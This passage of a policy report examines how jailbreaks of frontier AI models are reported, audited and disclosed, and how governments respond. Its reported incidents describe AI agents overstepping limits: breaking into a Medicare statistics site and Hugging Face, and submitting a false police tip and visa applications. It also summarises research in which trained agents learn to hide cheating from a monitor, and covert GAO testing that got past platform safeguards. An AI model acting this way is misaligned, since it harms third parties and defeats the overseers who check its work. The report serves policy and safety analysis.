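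Even a fix that passes all these tests may leave the wider class of jailbreaks open. There are too many possible prompts to test them all, and an attacker may combine methods that the testers tried only separately. Restructuring the safeguards, as Anthropic did in 2025, is a better response than blocking one attack. The redesign also needs testing, ideally by a second team that doesn't know which attacks prompted it.

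Officials should describe a successful retest by the effort it involved, such as "two experts found no working variant in 40 hours". Anyone who later finds one in three hours will then know how much the earlier result overstated the difficulty. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after Anthropic's fix, but outsiders cannot make this kind of comparison without published figures.

### The access testers need

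The 2025 accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI show what government testers can use when a developer cooperates.

| Access | How it helps | Who reported giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards still in development | Testers can try a fix before users depend on it | Both |
| A model without its usual safeguards | Testers can measure how much capability the jailbreak costs | Both |
| Internal rules on prohibited content | Testers can distinguish a failure from an answer the developer meant to allow | Both |
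| Classifier scores | Testers can see how close an attack came to detection | Anthropic |
| The safety monitor's written reasoning | Testers can see why the monitor missed an attack | OpenAI |
| Documented vulnerabilities | Testers can look for related weaknesses | Anthropic |
| The ability to switch off some safeguards and account bans | Testers can examine one layer at a time | OpenAI |

This access makes testing faster but less realistic, so the final test of a fix should use an ordinary account with every safeguard switched on.

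Neither company says it gave testers its complete record of jailbreak reports from staff, customers and bounty programmes. Anthropic's documented vulnerabilities come closest, but Anthropic compiled them itself.

### Whether the developer reported everything

A developer can leave a jailbreak out of its reports deliberately or because it never noticed the jailbreak. Even leading companies can miss serious incidents. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) recounts that OpenAI realised its own agents had broken into Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced the hack. Methods of checking for omissions differ in whether they can detect deliberate withholding, unnoticed jailbreaks or both.

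| Method | Finds jailbreaks the developer withheld | Finds jailbreaks the developer missed | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document requests | Yes, if the question covers them | No | Officials knowing what to ask |
| Outside auditors | Yes, with full access to records | Only if they also test the model | The auditor's access and independence |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Rarely | An employee who knows and is willing to speak |
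| Penalties for false statements | Indirectly, by discouraging lies | No | Proof that the developer knew |
| Independent government testing | Only when compared with the developer's records | Yes | The testers' skill and time |

Officials requesting documents should avoid terms that the developer can define narrowly. A company asked for its "universal jailbreaks" could leave out an attack that worked on seven of eight questions. Officials should instead ask for every report the company has received since a given date that describes a technique for getting prohibited help with cyberattacks or weapons, whatever grade the company gave it. They should also ask when each report arrived and whom the company told. The EU AI Office can fine a developer for an incomplete answer, which gives its requests more force than a voluntary inquiry.

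Penalties for false statements work best alongside such a request. US federal law allows up to five years in prison for knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material. The same law covers concealing a material fact, but generally only if the person had a duty to disclose it, so a company that nobody has asked about jailbreaks can often stay silent. If an executive has to sign a statement that a list of jailbreaks is complete, a deliberate omission becomes much riskier. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the executive knew about the missing jailbreak.

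### Auditors and whistleblowers

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Each company also agreed to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

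An auditor could compare a company's internal records with what it told the government, which no outside tester can do. But the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the audits. Each company also hires its own auditor, who might not have to tell the government about an unreported jailbreak.

Auditors may not look for jailbreaks. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, the planned controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes an AI agent exceeding its instructions better than a user getting past a model's refusals. A company that wants its audit to cover jailbreaks should name them in the auditor's contract and include access to bounty submissions, customer complaints and correspondence with government testers.

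An auditor can also use outside sources to check that the company's records are complete. Researchers and other developers could give the auditor the dates of reports they sent to the company, without the prompts. The auditor would then look for each report in the company's records. A missing report would show that the company's intake is failing, even if nobody hid anything.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its records. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may also report violations of the Act. Large developers must have an anonymous internal channel for these concerns.

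This protection can apply before anyone is harmed, unlike most of SB 53's duties to report incidents. An employee could be protected for revealing an unused jailbreak that gives expert help with biological weapons, even if the company did not have to report it. But the protection does not clearly extend to outside contractors or bounty hunters, who find many jailbreaks. The EU's whistleblower rules do cover contractors and former staff, and have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

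Both sets of rules depend on someone taking a personal risk. Perhaps only a few people at a company know about a severe jailbreak, so even an anonymous report might reveal who sent it.

### Late notices from OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in 2026, in which AI agents acted in ways their developers had not authorised, show how long it can take governments to learn about a problem. Neither was a jailbreak, so they are indirect evidence about how quickly developers would report one.

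On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending hacked into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

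OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company did not notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and agency staff first noticed the message about 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

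OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find and document the breach, then at least 29 days to report it. A short legal deadline that started when the company learned of the breach could have reduced only the second delay. Reducing the first would have required better monitoring. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days, and a well-staffed contact point for urgent reports might have saved most of them.

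The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

Anthropic's incident was less serious. In July its Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The two months include the time before Anthropic detected the tip, so they do not show how long the company knew before telling the police.

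In both cases an outside organisation was affected and could have found traces of what had happened. A jailbreak found in a company's own tests leaves no traces outside the company, so the company could delay reporting it for longer without anyone noticing. But when an outside researcher reports a jailbreak, the company cannot easily dispute when it learned of the problem.

In October the US government's AI task force demanded faster reporting of agent incidents, telling companies to report and immediately remedy rogue behaviour by their products, as Gold (2026) describes in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force acted because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. It warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Companies may not read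 the instruction as covering jailbreaks, because a user jailbreaking a model is not obviously "rogue behaviour" by the model.

### The GAO test of four AI platforms

A government can also look for jailbreaks without relying on developers. GAO covertly tested the four most-used AI platforms (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) in spring 2026 and released the results on November 18. Investigators asked two of the platforms, chosen at random, for help with a car bomb attack and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid.

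All four platforms produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, including a target and a method, in less than 12 hours each. The safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO removed sensitive details from the public version and did not disclose which platform gave which result.

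GAO acknowledges that the information was not new. It was concerned that the platforms assembled it into a workable plan in hours, when the same work might otherwise take weeks or months. Saving time helps an attacker less than gaining knowledge that was previously out of reach, but it could still matter to someone who would have given up during weeks of research.

The results are good evidence that ordinary users could get past the safeguards of all four platforms at the time. They do not support ranking the platforms, because GAO tested each one only once and used different scenarios. Even if the four tests are treated as one sample, four successes out of four are compatible with a success rate as low as 40%. The companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the tests, so the results may have been out of date by November.

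GAO's test could not show whether the companies already knew about the techniques that worked. To find out, officials would have to compare the results with the companies' own reports. Ecologists similarly compare two separate counts to estimate how many animals live in an area.

Suppose a developer has reported 60 jailbreaks, and independent testers then find 20, of which 15 are on the developer's list. The list contains three quarters of what the testers found. If it contains the same share of all jailbreaks, there are about 80 in total and 20 are missing. The real total is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy ones. Officials would also need a consistent rule for when two similar prompts count as one jailbreak. They could then search the developer's records for the five unreported jailbreaks, which should show whether the developer withheld them or never found them.

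### Whether penalties encourage concealment

Penalties for safety failures could lead developers to hide them instead of preventing them. Michael Hochberg, who studies evolution at the University of Montpellier and the Santa Fe Institute, has built a mathematical model of a similar problem in AI training. In it, an AI agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat secretly, or report that a task is impossible. Training reinforces whichever behaviour earns the most reward.

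Successful cheating earns a reward of 1. The developer then adds a penalty, so that an agent loses the reward whenever a monitor catches it cheating. The expected payoffs are:

- open cheating: 1 − *d*ₒ − *k*
- concealed cheating: 1 − *d*ₖ − *c* − *k*

Here *d*ₒ and *d*ₖ are the chances that the monitor catches open and concealed cheating, *k* is the cost of cheating, and *c* is the extra cost of concealing it. A cheater does better by concealing the cheating than by cheating openly whenever *d*ₒ − *d*ₖ is greater than *c*.

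Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating, with *k* at 0.01 and *c* at 0.02. Open cheating then yields an expected net reward of 0.09, and concealed cheating yields 0.87. Honest work on an impossible task yields nothing, so the agent learns to conceal its cheating. The monitor would have to catch more than 97% of concealed cheating to make honest work the better option on such a task. When the agent expects an honest attempt to succeed, the penalty can work as intended and make it stop cheating.

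Hochberg finds that removing the reward for cheating, for example by repairing a flawed test, does not favour concealment in the model. Rewarding the agent for honestly reporting that a task is impossible can also help, but in many simulations this failed unless the developer introduced the reward before the penalty.

Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which researchers had penalised coding models that a deception detector flagged. The detector gave the final model a low deception score in 119 runs, but in 75 of those, the model's pass rate was more than ten percentage points higher on the tests it could see than on the full set. A low score from the detector used in training was therefore weak evidence that the model had solved the problems properly.

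The same data do not show that penalties made concealment worse. Gaps of more than 30 percentage points appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in 13 of 90 runs with the largest penalty. Hochberg acknowledges this and notes that nobody has tested whether the model's conditions hold when developers train large language models.

The study is even weaker evidence about companies, because it does not measure how they respond to fines, and a company, unlike a model in training, has a reputation to protect and employees who may refuse to hide a danger. A law can also punish concealing a jailbreak more heavily than having one, whereas Hochberg's model penalizes both kinds of detected cheating alike. The basic incentive still applies, though. If a government punishes only the jailbreaks it hears about and rarely discovers hidden ones, a company that reports honestly can end up worse off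 than one that stays silent.

Hochberg's recommendations for reporting apply to companies more directly. He wants developers to report incidents and near misses to an independent body, and to state how long each took to detect, what they changed, and whether an independent monitor later confirmed the fix. For a jailbreak, a developer could add the date it first learned of the technique and the results of the retest, including the variants that still worked. The developer should leave out, as Hochberg does, monitoring details that could help someone evade detection.

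## What the government may do with a report, and how that affects willingness to report

US officials who receive a jailbreak report can ask for a fix or warn people at risk without any special power, but no federal statute clearly lets them take an AI model off the market. In June 2026 they used export controls to get that result. Critics feared that such orders would discourage companies from cooperating, though there is no public evidence so far that anyone has withheld a jailbreak because of the June order.

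### Responses from no action to withdrawal

Officials may do nothing with a voluntary report, since no federal law requires CAISI or any other agency to act on it. Doing nothing is usually right if the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new. A short written explanation would still help the person who reported it, who otherwise cannot tell whether anyone tested the jailbreak.

Officials can ask the developer to patch the jailbreak. CAISI cannot order a patch, but the EU AI Office can require a developer to reduce risks. Still, a request from US officials may come with an implied threat. At a House hearing in July, a congressman questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the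 models", as S&P Global (2026) reports. He was describing what could happen to companies that did not follow the June executive order, whose framework is officially voluntary.

The government needs little legal authority to warn likely targets. CNAS suggests that if a jailbreak unlocks cyberattack capabilities, the government should help secure the systems attackers would probably choose. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to fix a weakness but can generally only advise private companies. Officials can reach providers of essential services through the clearinghouse the government launched in July, although it deals with software vulnerabilities. It can be a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, so a warning may have to omit how the developer's safeguards work.

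The government can also limit who uses a model if it can base the limit on export control law. On June 26 it dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. No export order against OpenAI is public, so a developer may accept limits that officials have not formally imposed.

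Withdrawal is the most severe response and has the least certain legal basis. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the government imposed on Fable 5 the licensing system that its June executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier. That is a fair criticism of the policy but a weaker legal argument, because the disclaimer does not cancel powers Congress has granted in other statutes.

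Officials also gave different accounts of what would end the withdrawal. David Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. But an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). If that official was right, Anthropic could not have ended the withdrawal by fixing its safeguards.

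### The export control route

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, requiring a licence for transfers to any destination or to any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report that quotes the letter. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reasons.

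The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) counts both sending an item out of the United States and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as exports. The second kind is called a deemed export. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

The ban on foreign nationals led to a shutdown for everyone because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. An IP address shows only a rough location, and guessing was risky because a wilful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

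The directive relied mainly on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It lets BIS require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" of a "military-intelligence end use" in China, Russia or certain other countries. Such a use broadly means developing, producing, operating or repairing military items to support an armed service's intelligence arm. BIS reviews applications for these licences with a presumption of denial.

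Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd to apply a rule about specific countries to all foreign nationals, and notes that the letter named no military-intelligence use. A China-linked group's suspected access to Mythos might have counted as such a use, but the letter is not reported to have mentioned it.

The letter also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the statute's process for identifying such technologies. That process involves other agencies and public notice. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one.

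### Whether the order would survive in court

The main legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's authority plausible but distinguishes controlling a model's weights from controlling its outputs and access to it.

Weights are the easiest to control because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people needed to repair the safeguards. An output might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such outputs.

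Commerce therefore had to show that access itself was an export, and the Harvard Law Review essay gives good reasons to doubt that. In 2016 BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers (distillation). But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

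In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that legislators did not think existing law covered such access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, limits remote access to computing power by controlling the chips in data centres. It does not settle whether export controls cover remote access to models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also removed the control-list entry for AI model weights, which BIS had said in 2025 it would not enforce.

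Other powers might not have served the government better. The Treasury has used emergency economic powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the statute granting those powers exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

A challenger with good arguments could still lose, because the U.S. Code exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections normally used to challenge agency decisions as arbitrary. The challenger would probably have to show that the department had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that code is speech, a principle courts recognised in disputes over encryption exports in the 1990s. That argument is stronger for published code than for paid access to a model whose code stays secret.

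*Echoes of Export Control Past* (Forecast International, 2026) cautions that courts also give the government leeway on national security. But judges may still examine the evidence. In the separate case over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim".

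No court ruled on the Fable 5 directive. Legion LegalTech, a US customer of Anthropic, sued on June 23, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under several laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The regulations' wording favours a challenger on the question of access by ordinary users, but the limits on judicial review favour the government. A developer that received a similar order would probably comply and negotiate, because winning in court could take longer than the nearly three weeks that Fable 5 was offline.

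### The deterrence argument

Security specialists told Axios in June that developers afraid of punishment might strip their models of abilities that defenders rely on. Fear of punishment could also discourage reporting. Suppose a shutdown would cost a developer $1 billion, and officials order one after 10% of voluntary reports. Reporting then has an expected cost of $100 million. Suppose also that if the developer stays silent, there is a 20% chance that somebody else tells the government, which then orders a shutdown 30% of the time. The expected cost of silence is $60 million, so the developer has a financial reason not to report.

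These figures are invented, but they show how a government could change the incentive to report. If it halved the risk of a shutdown after a voluntary report, reporting would cost $50 million and become cheaper than not reporting. If it left that risk unchanged but found 40% of unreported jailbreaks through its own testing, not reporting would cost $120 million.

The Fable 5 case is an imperfect test of this argument because Amazon reported the jailbreak, but it was Anthropic's product that was shut down. Developers might conclude that they should tell the government before someone else does. The case gives a company in Amazon's position a clearer reason to hesitate. Amazon's warning helped take offline a product of a company in which it had invested billions, so another investor might tell only the developer.

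The counterargument is that a warning is of little use to a government that cannot act on it. If a jailbreak gave thousands of people expert help with a pathogen, the person reporting it would want officials to do more than ask for a patch. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical merits later.

As in the Fable 5 case, that reply justifies a short suspension better than a long one, because after a week of testing, uncertainty is no longer enough reason to keep the model offline.

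### Behaviour since June 2026

There is no public evidence that a company or researcher has withheld a jailbreak from the government because of the Fable 5 order, but anyone who did would have good reason not to say so.

Companies have visibly become mostly more cooperative. Anthropic opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks and promised to notify the government of significant ones, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. But both companies had reason to fear another order, so their cooperation does not show that they would volunteer a damaging report.

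Moussouris wrote in June that nobody could develop or release new frontier models if this was the administration's best approach. Developers have released several since, including GPT-6 Astra in September. There is no clear evidence that they removed defensive abilities from their models, although Anthropic's new classifier blocked more legitimate work than before.

Researchers have publicly complained more about developers' contracts than about government punishment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that skilled testers may already be avoiding bounty programmes, and quote one who was reluctant to sign a non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology programme. Their evidence comes from online comments, so it does not show how many testers have stayed away.

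### Fear of lawsuits

Negligence generally means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger, so a dated report showing that the developer knew about a jailbreak can help a victim sue. Federal courts do not let plaintiffs use repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, but that rule does not protect a report written before the injury.

Not reporting a jailbreak protects a company less in a lawsuit than it seems to, because a plaintiff can usually obtain internal messages and test results, and a jury may judge the company more harshly for hiding a danger than for reporting it. Reporting is riskiest when the company's other records are vague, because the report may then be the clearest proof of what the company knew.

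Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Illinois SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, as evidence that developers worry about lawsuits. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 but backed away from it after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against it and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". This shows that OpenAI wanted protection from liability, but not that any developer has ignored a jailbreak report for fear of being sued.

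A broad limit on liability would also reduce the financial pressure to fix jailbreaks. A narrower rule could keep the report itself out of evidence while letting victims prove the same facts from other records. Congress included such a protection in the 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies.

### Reports from rivals

A company can gain customers if the government shuts down a competitor's model, so it has an incentive to report that competitor's jailbreaks and exaggerate them. There is no evidence that a rival hoping to win customers triggered the Fable 5 order. But developers who expect such reports may restrict who can test their models or respond with accusations of their own.

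Officials should not reject a report because it comes from a rival of the model's developer, since rivals may have the best testers. They should also run the same tasks on the rival's own models, so that a company would gain less from reporting a weakness that its own models share. The members of Congress who wrote to the Commerce Department asked whether it had evaluated all models against the same standard.

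### Whether an agency could keep a jailbreak for its own use

Intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret so that they can use them for spying. The United States decides whether to do so through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, agencies submit newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. A board from several departments and agencies weighs the danger each flaw poses to the product's users against its value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, then decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret. The charter favours disclosure in most cases.

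The process probably does not cover most jailbreaks. Its definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include some of them, but the charter excludes misusing a product's existing features to make it work in a non-standard way. Typing a prompt that gets a forbidden answer is close to that. An attack that hijacks an AI agent and takes over a computer is more likely to qualify. If a jailbroken model finds an unknown software flaw, the flaw could qualify even if the jailbreak does not. No known public decision has settled how the process treats jailbreaks.

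If the process does not apply, an agency that wants to keep a jailbreak does not have to put the decision before the board. CNAS proposes the NSA as one of the two agencies that would receive jailbreak reports, but the NSA would be an especially awkward recipient because it gathers intelligence and runs the process's secretariat. China's use of reported vulnerabilities has raised similar suspicions.

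A US agency, like a Chinese one, can usually ask a domestic developer for a model without safeguards, so it may have less need to keep a reported jailbreak for its own use. A jailbreak would be more useful if the developer refused, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on the use of the company's models. There is no public evidence that a US agency has kept a reported jailbreak for its own use. A finder can reduce that risk by telling the developer at the same time.

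### What aviation does differently

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme the next year. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details and warns the FAA and others about hazards. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. It also waives penalties for many accidental violations if the person reports within ten days and meets other conditions. The system receives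 roughly 100,000 reports a year.

A regulator can protect people who report problems and still act against hazards. In aviation, for example, the FAA can ground an unsafe type of aircraft, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, without punishing a pilot who reported a problem.

The comparison with pilots who report to NASA works better for researchers and employees than for developers. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but any report that names Fable 5 also identifies Anthropic. Pilots also mainly fear a personal penalty, whereas a developer may fear losing its main product.

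### Safe harbour, separation and published criteria

A safe harbour protects people from specified penalties if they meet certain conditions. For researchers, it could rule out prosecution and lawsuits over careful testing that they report promptly. The Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 against prosecuting good-faith security research. But the policy does not clearly cover every jailbreak, and it does not stop a developer from suing researchers or closing their accounts. For developers, a safe harbour could waive fines for a jailbreak they reported within a few days, unless they had lied or ignored earlier warnings.

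A waiver of fines would not have helped Anthropic, which lost access to its market through an export restriction that officials presented as protection against a threat. A safe harbour that also prevented such restrictions would be dangerous, because a developer could keep a harmful model on sale by reporting its flaws. Developers need both protection from penalties and limits on when and for how long officials can intervene.

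People might be more willing to give details if the body that receives reports were separate from the one that punishes. CAISI and BIS both answer to the Secretary of Commerce, so a developer may doubt that a report to CAISI will stay with its technical staff. An independent clearinghouse would be more separate from enforcement. It could promise to protect a finder's identity, but it would still have to tell officials about a severe jailbreak that needed urgent action.

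Published criteria would help most with the problem exposed in June, which is that nobody outside the government can tell how much evidence it required for the order. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and was not "based on a phone call", but the Commerce Department has not published that evaluation.

A short set of criteria might let officials suspend a model if a jailbreak appeared to give serious help that other public models did not, and if the developer could not block it quickly. Officials would give written reasons within a day, name the test that could end the suspension, and review the suspension every week. Under these rules, they could have suspended Fable 5 on June 12, when nobody had yet published a comparison with other models. They would have had to restore it after testing unless the results showed a real capability gain.

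In September the government's framework for reviewing frontier models was still unpublished, and even the companies consulted on it were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Until the framework is published, a company considering a report cannot check whether it limits what officials may do with the report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework. The government may not want to reveal classified thresholds, but it could publish the procedure and keep the most sensitive tests secret.

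## Deciding what to make public, and when

After reporting a jailbreak to a developer or a government, the finder still has to decide how much to make public. Publishing every detail lets outsiders check the finding but also gives attackers a working method. If the finder publishes nothing, users and policymakers have to rely on the developer's word. When a jailbreak is serious, the finder should usually keep the working prompt and any dangerous outputs private, but eventually publish that the jailbreak exists, how severe it is and how each developer responded.

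### Five levels of publication

| What the finder publishes | Who gains | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| That the jailbreak exists, and which models it affects | Users can take precautions, rival developers know to test their own models, and policymakers learn that safeguards failed | They learn which models are worth attacking |
| Its severity | Policymakers and users can judge how urgent the problem is | They learn which jailbreaks are worth looking for |
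| The kind of technique | Rival developers can test related attacks, and researchers can study why they work | A starting point that may save a skilled attacker days of work |
| Sample outputs | Researchers and policymakers can check that the answers are really harmful | Possibly the dangerous information itself |
| The working prompt | Researchers and rival developers can reproduce the attack exactly | All they need to repeat it, even without skill |

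Sample outputs can do more lasting harm than the prompt that produced them, because a developer can block the prompt but nobody can withdraw instructions for a weapon once people have copied them. An exploit, by contrast, becomes less dangerous as users patch the flaw it depends on. A finder can often publish a specialist's written opinion of a dangerous output instead of the output itself.

The working prompt rarely needs to be public. Rival developers and established researchers benefit most from having it, and the finder can send it to them privately, as FAR.AI does with the full version of its leaderboard report. Publishing the prompt would mainly extend access to people the finder has no reason to trust.

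### Arguments for openness and for secrecy

Public disclosure lets outsiders check a developer's claims about severity, which matters because developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models. It also warns people who use other affected models, whose developers may not have heard about the problem.

Publicity can also push a developer to act. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks that doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement, but it kept that requirement for its biology programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, reasoning that biological misuse is at least as serious a risk. The timing supports their explanation, although Anthropic may also consider biological details too dangerous for an open programme.

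Secrecy becomes less useful over time because other people may find the same jailbreak. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an attacker discovers it independently. The chance that an attacker has discovered it is then 14% after three months and 46% after a year. A developer that takes a year to fix a secret jailbreak may therefore leave the public exposed to a danger nobody has warned them about.

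Too much secrecy can also lead to worse disclosures. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. They cite a researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities as an example of what can happen when a vendor threatens legal action or breaks its promises to finders.

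The strongest argument for secrecy is that some harm cannot be undone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Such groups could use a published prompt immediately, but a developer might need weeks to block it and its variants. If the prompt also worked on other companies' models, it would remain useful after the first developer fixed its own.

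These arguments only partly conflict, because the benefits of openness come mostly from publishing the jailbreak's existence, its severity and the developer's response, while the dangers come mostly from publishing the prompt and the outputs. The hardest decision is whether to describe the technique. A general description adds little risk if the technique is already well known and the developers have blocked most variants. If the technique is new and still works somewhere, the finder should wait before describing it.

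### Why a software embargo is a poor fit

When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out. Users who install the patch are safe from that flaw even after the details are public.

A jailbreak of a hosted model is in one respect easier to fix than a software vulnerability, because the developer can update the model's safeguards for everyone at once without waiting for users to install anything. If the fix were complete, the embargo could be shorter than for software.

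Fixes for jailbreaks are often partial, so publication is not necessarily safe once a fix is released. The slowest developer controls the publication date if an embargo lasts until every affected developer has finished its fix. If the jailbreak works on an open-weight model, some copies will never get the fix, because the developer cannot update a model that people have already downloaded.

The finder can deal with this by setting a different end for each level of publication:

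- The jailbreak's existence, severity and the developers' responses become public on a fixed date.
- The kind of technique becomes public only after retests show that variants mostly fail on the affected models.
- The prompt and dangerous outputs stay private unless someone makes a specific case for releasing them.

This stops a developer from keeping the whole finding secret by delaying a fix, without forcing the finder to publish something that attackers could still use.

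### What the reporting programmes allow

The table compares the terms that developers and researchers described between April and August 2026.

| Programme | Who can report | What the finder may publish | Telling other developers | Telling a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | The findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Explicitly allowed | No specific term described |
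| Anthropic, biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Only that the programme exists and that they take part | Requires Anthropic's consent | No published exception to the consent rule |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing about the finding without OpenAI's consent | Not clearly allowed | No published exception |
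| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | No programme for jailbreaks | No programme agreement limits publication | No programme agreement limits it | No programme agreement limits it |

The cyber programme is the most open but covers only one model. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1, so a finder should check which versions the programme now covers.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty pages mention only biology, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the two bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Either programme may therefore not accept a jailbreak for chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

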